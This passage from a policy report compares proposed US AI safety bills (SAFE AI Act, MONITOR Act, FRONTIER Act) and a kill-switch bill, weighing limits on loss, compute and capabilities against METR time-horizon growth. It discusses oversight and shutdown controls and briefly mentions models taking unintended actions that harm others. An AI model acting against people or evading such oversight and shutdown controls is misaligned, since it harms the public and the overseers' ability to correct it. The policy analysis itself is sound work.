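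A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers a limit on loss to a limit on compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. However, Pachocki admits that publishing loss figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Limits on loss, compute and tested capabilities each miss something different, so using several would make evasion harder, much as chip companies combine methods of verification.

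### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, but Congress had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power over developers | Limits on the pace of research |
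|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, and a power to block models | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before release | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | A power to block models, but no binding federal standards | Not directly |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, applies its main control when a model is released. That would protect the public from a dangerous product, but by then a company could already have used the model to build a better one.

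The SAFE AI Act comes closer to the chip industry's controls because evaluators would also test models before companies use them internally. A government body could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this power would in effect let the body ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so they would take more of the harm into account when making decisions.

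The sponsors of the proposed AI safety legislation emphasize outside checks. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs says, "No industry gets to police itself". Chip companies do police themselves quite well, but they do so because faults cost them money.

A separate bill from July covers what happens if the earlier controls fail. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a requirement that developers keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Chipmakers lose that kind of control over a design once they have sold it. An AI company can still shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but somebody has to notice the problem in time.

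Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow 32-fold, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work, before most of the Act's measures applied.
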